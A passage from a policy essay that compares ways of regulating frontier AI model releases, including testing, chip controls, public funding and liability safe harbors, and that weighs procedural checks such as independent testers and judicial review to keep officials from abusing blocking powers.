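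Protecting developers from liability would not remove much danger. It would reward testing if the conditions were strict, but otherwise it would weaken one of the few reasons developers have to be careful. It would also leave victims without compensation unless the government set up a fund. The FRONTIER Act's July text gives organizations that assess models almost complete immunity, except for deaths and serious injuries that they cause through willful misconduct. That may persuade more organizations to become assessors, but it also makes them less worried about missing something, although they could lose their license over a serious failure.

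### Chips instead of weights

Governments can control chips more easily than weights, because chips are physical goods that a few companies make. The Next Web describes the June 2026 order against Anthropic as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. A chip exporter has fewer customers than an AI service and can check who they are, although Amodei says chip smuggling is rampant.

Chip controls put no direct burden on American open developers. But if the controls weakened Chinese open models, they would reduce competition much as a ban on weights would, though more slowly.

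Chip controls are also an imprecise way to prevent misuse, because they slow the training of harmless and dangerous models alike. Amodei supports them mainly for military reasons. He considers them the most direct way to stop authoritarian governments from building models stronger than America's, and says they help only indirectly against cyberattacks and biological attacks. The military argument may justify chip controls, but it doesn't make them a good substitute for testing.

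The effect of chip export controls on concentration depends largely on how officials apply them. If the Commerce Department decides each sale separately, it can favor one chipmaker or foreign government over another. A published limit on chip performance leaves less room for bargaining, although manufacturers may design chips that fall just under it.

### Public money

Governments could also pay for open models and for the computers to train them. The computing for Google's first Gemini Ultra model is estimated to have cost slightly less than $200 million, so a $2 billion fund could cover ten training runs of about that size. Today's best models probably cost much more, and the same fund might cover only one or two.

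A public program that published only its models' weights would waste part of its investment. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build a rival to Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data private. DeepSeek has since built strong models without Meta's data, but it had to collect its own. The program could require its developers to publish their data and training code too, which would help others build successors and not just adapt the released models.

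More open models would not reduce the danger and might increase it slightly. But public money could solve the hardest problem with mandatory testing, which is what to do for an open developer whose model fails. If a $200 million model failed a biology test, a grant could pay to retrain it without the dangerous material. The government would have to choose who got the money, and an administration could favor its friends. Independent reviewers and published criteria would reduce that risk, as they do for scientific grants.

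### The designs compared

The ratings in this table are judgments, because no country has tried most of these rules on AI.

| Design | How much danger it removes | Who bears the burden | How much discretion officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing very capable models, with a hold on those that fail | A substantial amount in biology if the tests work; little from foreign releases | Developers of strong models, above all open ones | Moderate, or low with published criteria and deadlines |
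| Approval before release | Somewhat more, since no covered model can go out unexamined | The same developers, plus customers who wait | High |
| Delayed open release | Some in hacking, little in biology | Open developers that catch up with closed labs | Moderate, since someone must decide which models are comparable |
| Liability safe harbor | Little, unless it requires testing | Victims who can no longer sue | Low, since courts apply it |
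| Chip controls | Some, by slowing foreign models; none from published weights | Chinese developers, chipmakers and buyers of open models | High for case-by-case licenses, lower for a fixed limit |
| Public funding | None directly, but it can pay for safer models | Taxpayers | Moderate, in choosing who gets the money |

Testing and public funding work better together than separately. Testing stops the most dangerous releases but can leave open developers with nothing to sell. Funding keeps those developers in the market but doesn't stop somebody else from publishing a dangerous model.

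### Keeping officials from abusing the power

Any rule that lets officials block a model gives them something to bargain with, so the procedure they follow matters as much as the test they apply. The amount of evidence for the proposed safeguards varies widely.

The evidence is strongest for **independent testers**. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists (2013) ran a randomized trial in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

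American AI proposals apply this lesson only partly. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires assessors to be independent of the industry and to disclose their funding, but each developer still hires its own assessor. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also let labs pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who wants the lab's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random would remove that reason and spare small developers from paying for their own tests.

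**Deadlines** make regulators faster, but they can make them careless. After a 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines, approvals came much sooner, partly because the fees paid for more staff. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data. An AI regulator would need enough staff to finish reviews on time and a way to get one short extension from a judge.

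**Published criteria** let a developer know in advance whether it will pass. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires the Commerce Secretary to explain an emergency order in writing, apply any relevant methods the department has published, and state what would end the order. The June order against Anthropic shows why this matters, but there is no good measure of how much such requirements restrain officials. Much also depends on the standard itself. Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its chance of catastrophe, and two honest officials could differ by a factor of a hundred when making that comparison. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and emergency powers only against "serious and immediate danger," which the bill's final text will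 have to define.

**Judicial review** works only if it is fast. Daniel Bernstein waited four years for an appeals court to rule on his encryption program, and any AI model would be obsolete by then. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and to prove their case there. Anthropic's draft bill is similar in that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act's July text, an order takes effect at once and a court can set it aside later.

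Whether a judge should rule before or after officials act probably depends on whether the model is open or closed. If a judge takes a week to decide about a closed model, the developer can still withdraw it, but a week is too long for an open model that people are already downloading. Officials could be allowed to hold an open release for ten days, after which it could go ahead unless a judge extended the hold.

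**Expiry dates** force officials to justify a restriction again, but they often renew it. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, emergency orders lapse unless the Secretary renews them. Renewal should require new evidence, because otherwise the expiry date will do little to limit the restriction.

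**Disclosure of lobbying** helps outsiders detect influence, but there is little evidence that it reduces that influence. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and two other economists (2012) used American disclosure records to show that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Anderljung and colleagues suggested stronger measures, such as moving staff between roles and making regulators wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated, but didn't test these on AI.

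The public learned about Anthropic's draft bill only because someone leaked it in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A month earlier, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others had urged senators to have the government, not AI companies, set the standards. Companies will still have to explain how their models work. But a law could require them to publish any bill they draft when they give it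 to a legislator, so that competitors and critics can respond before Congress votes.
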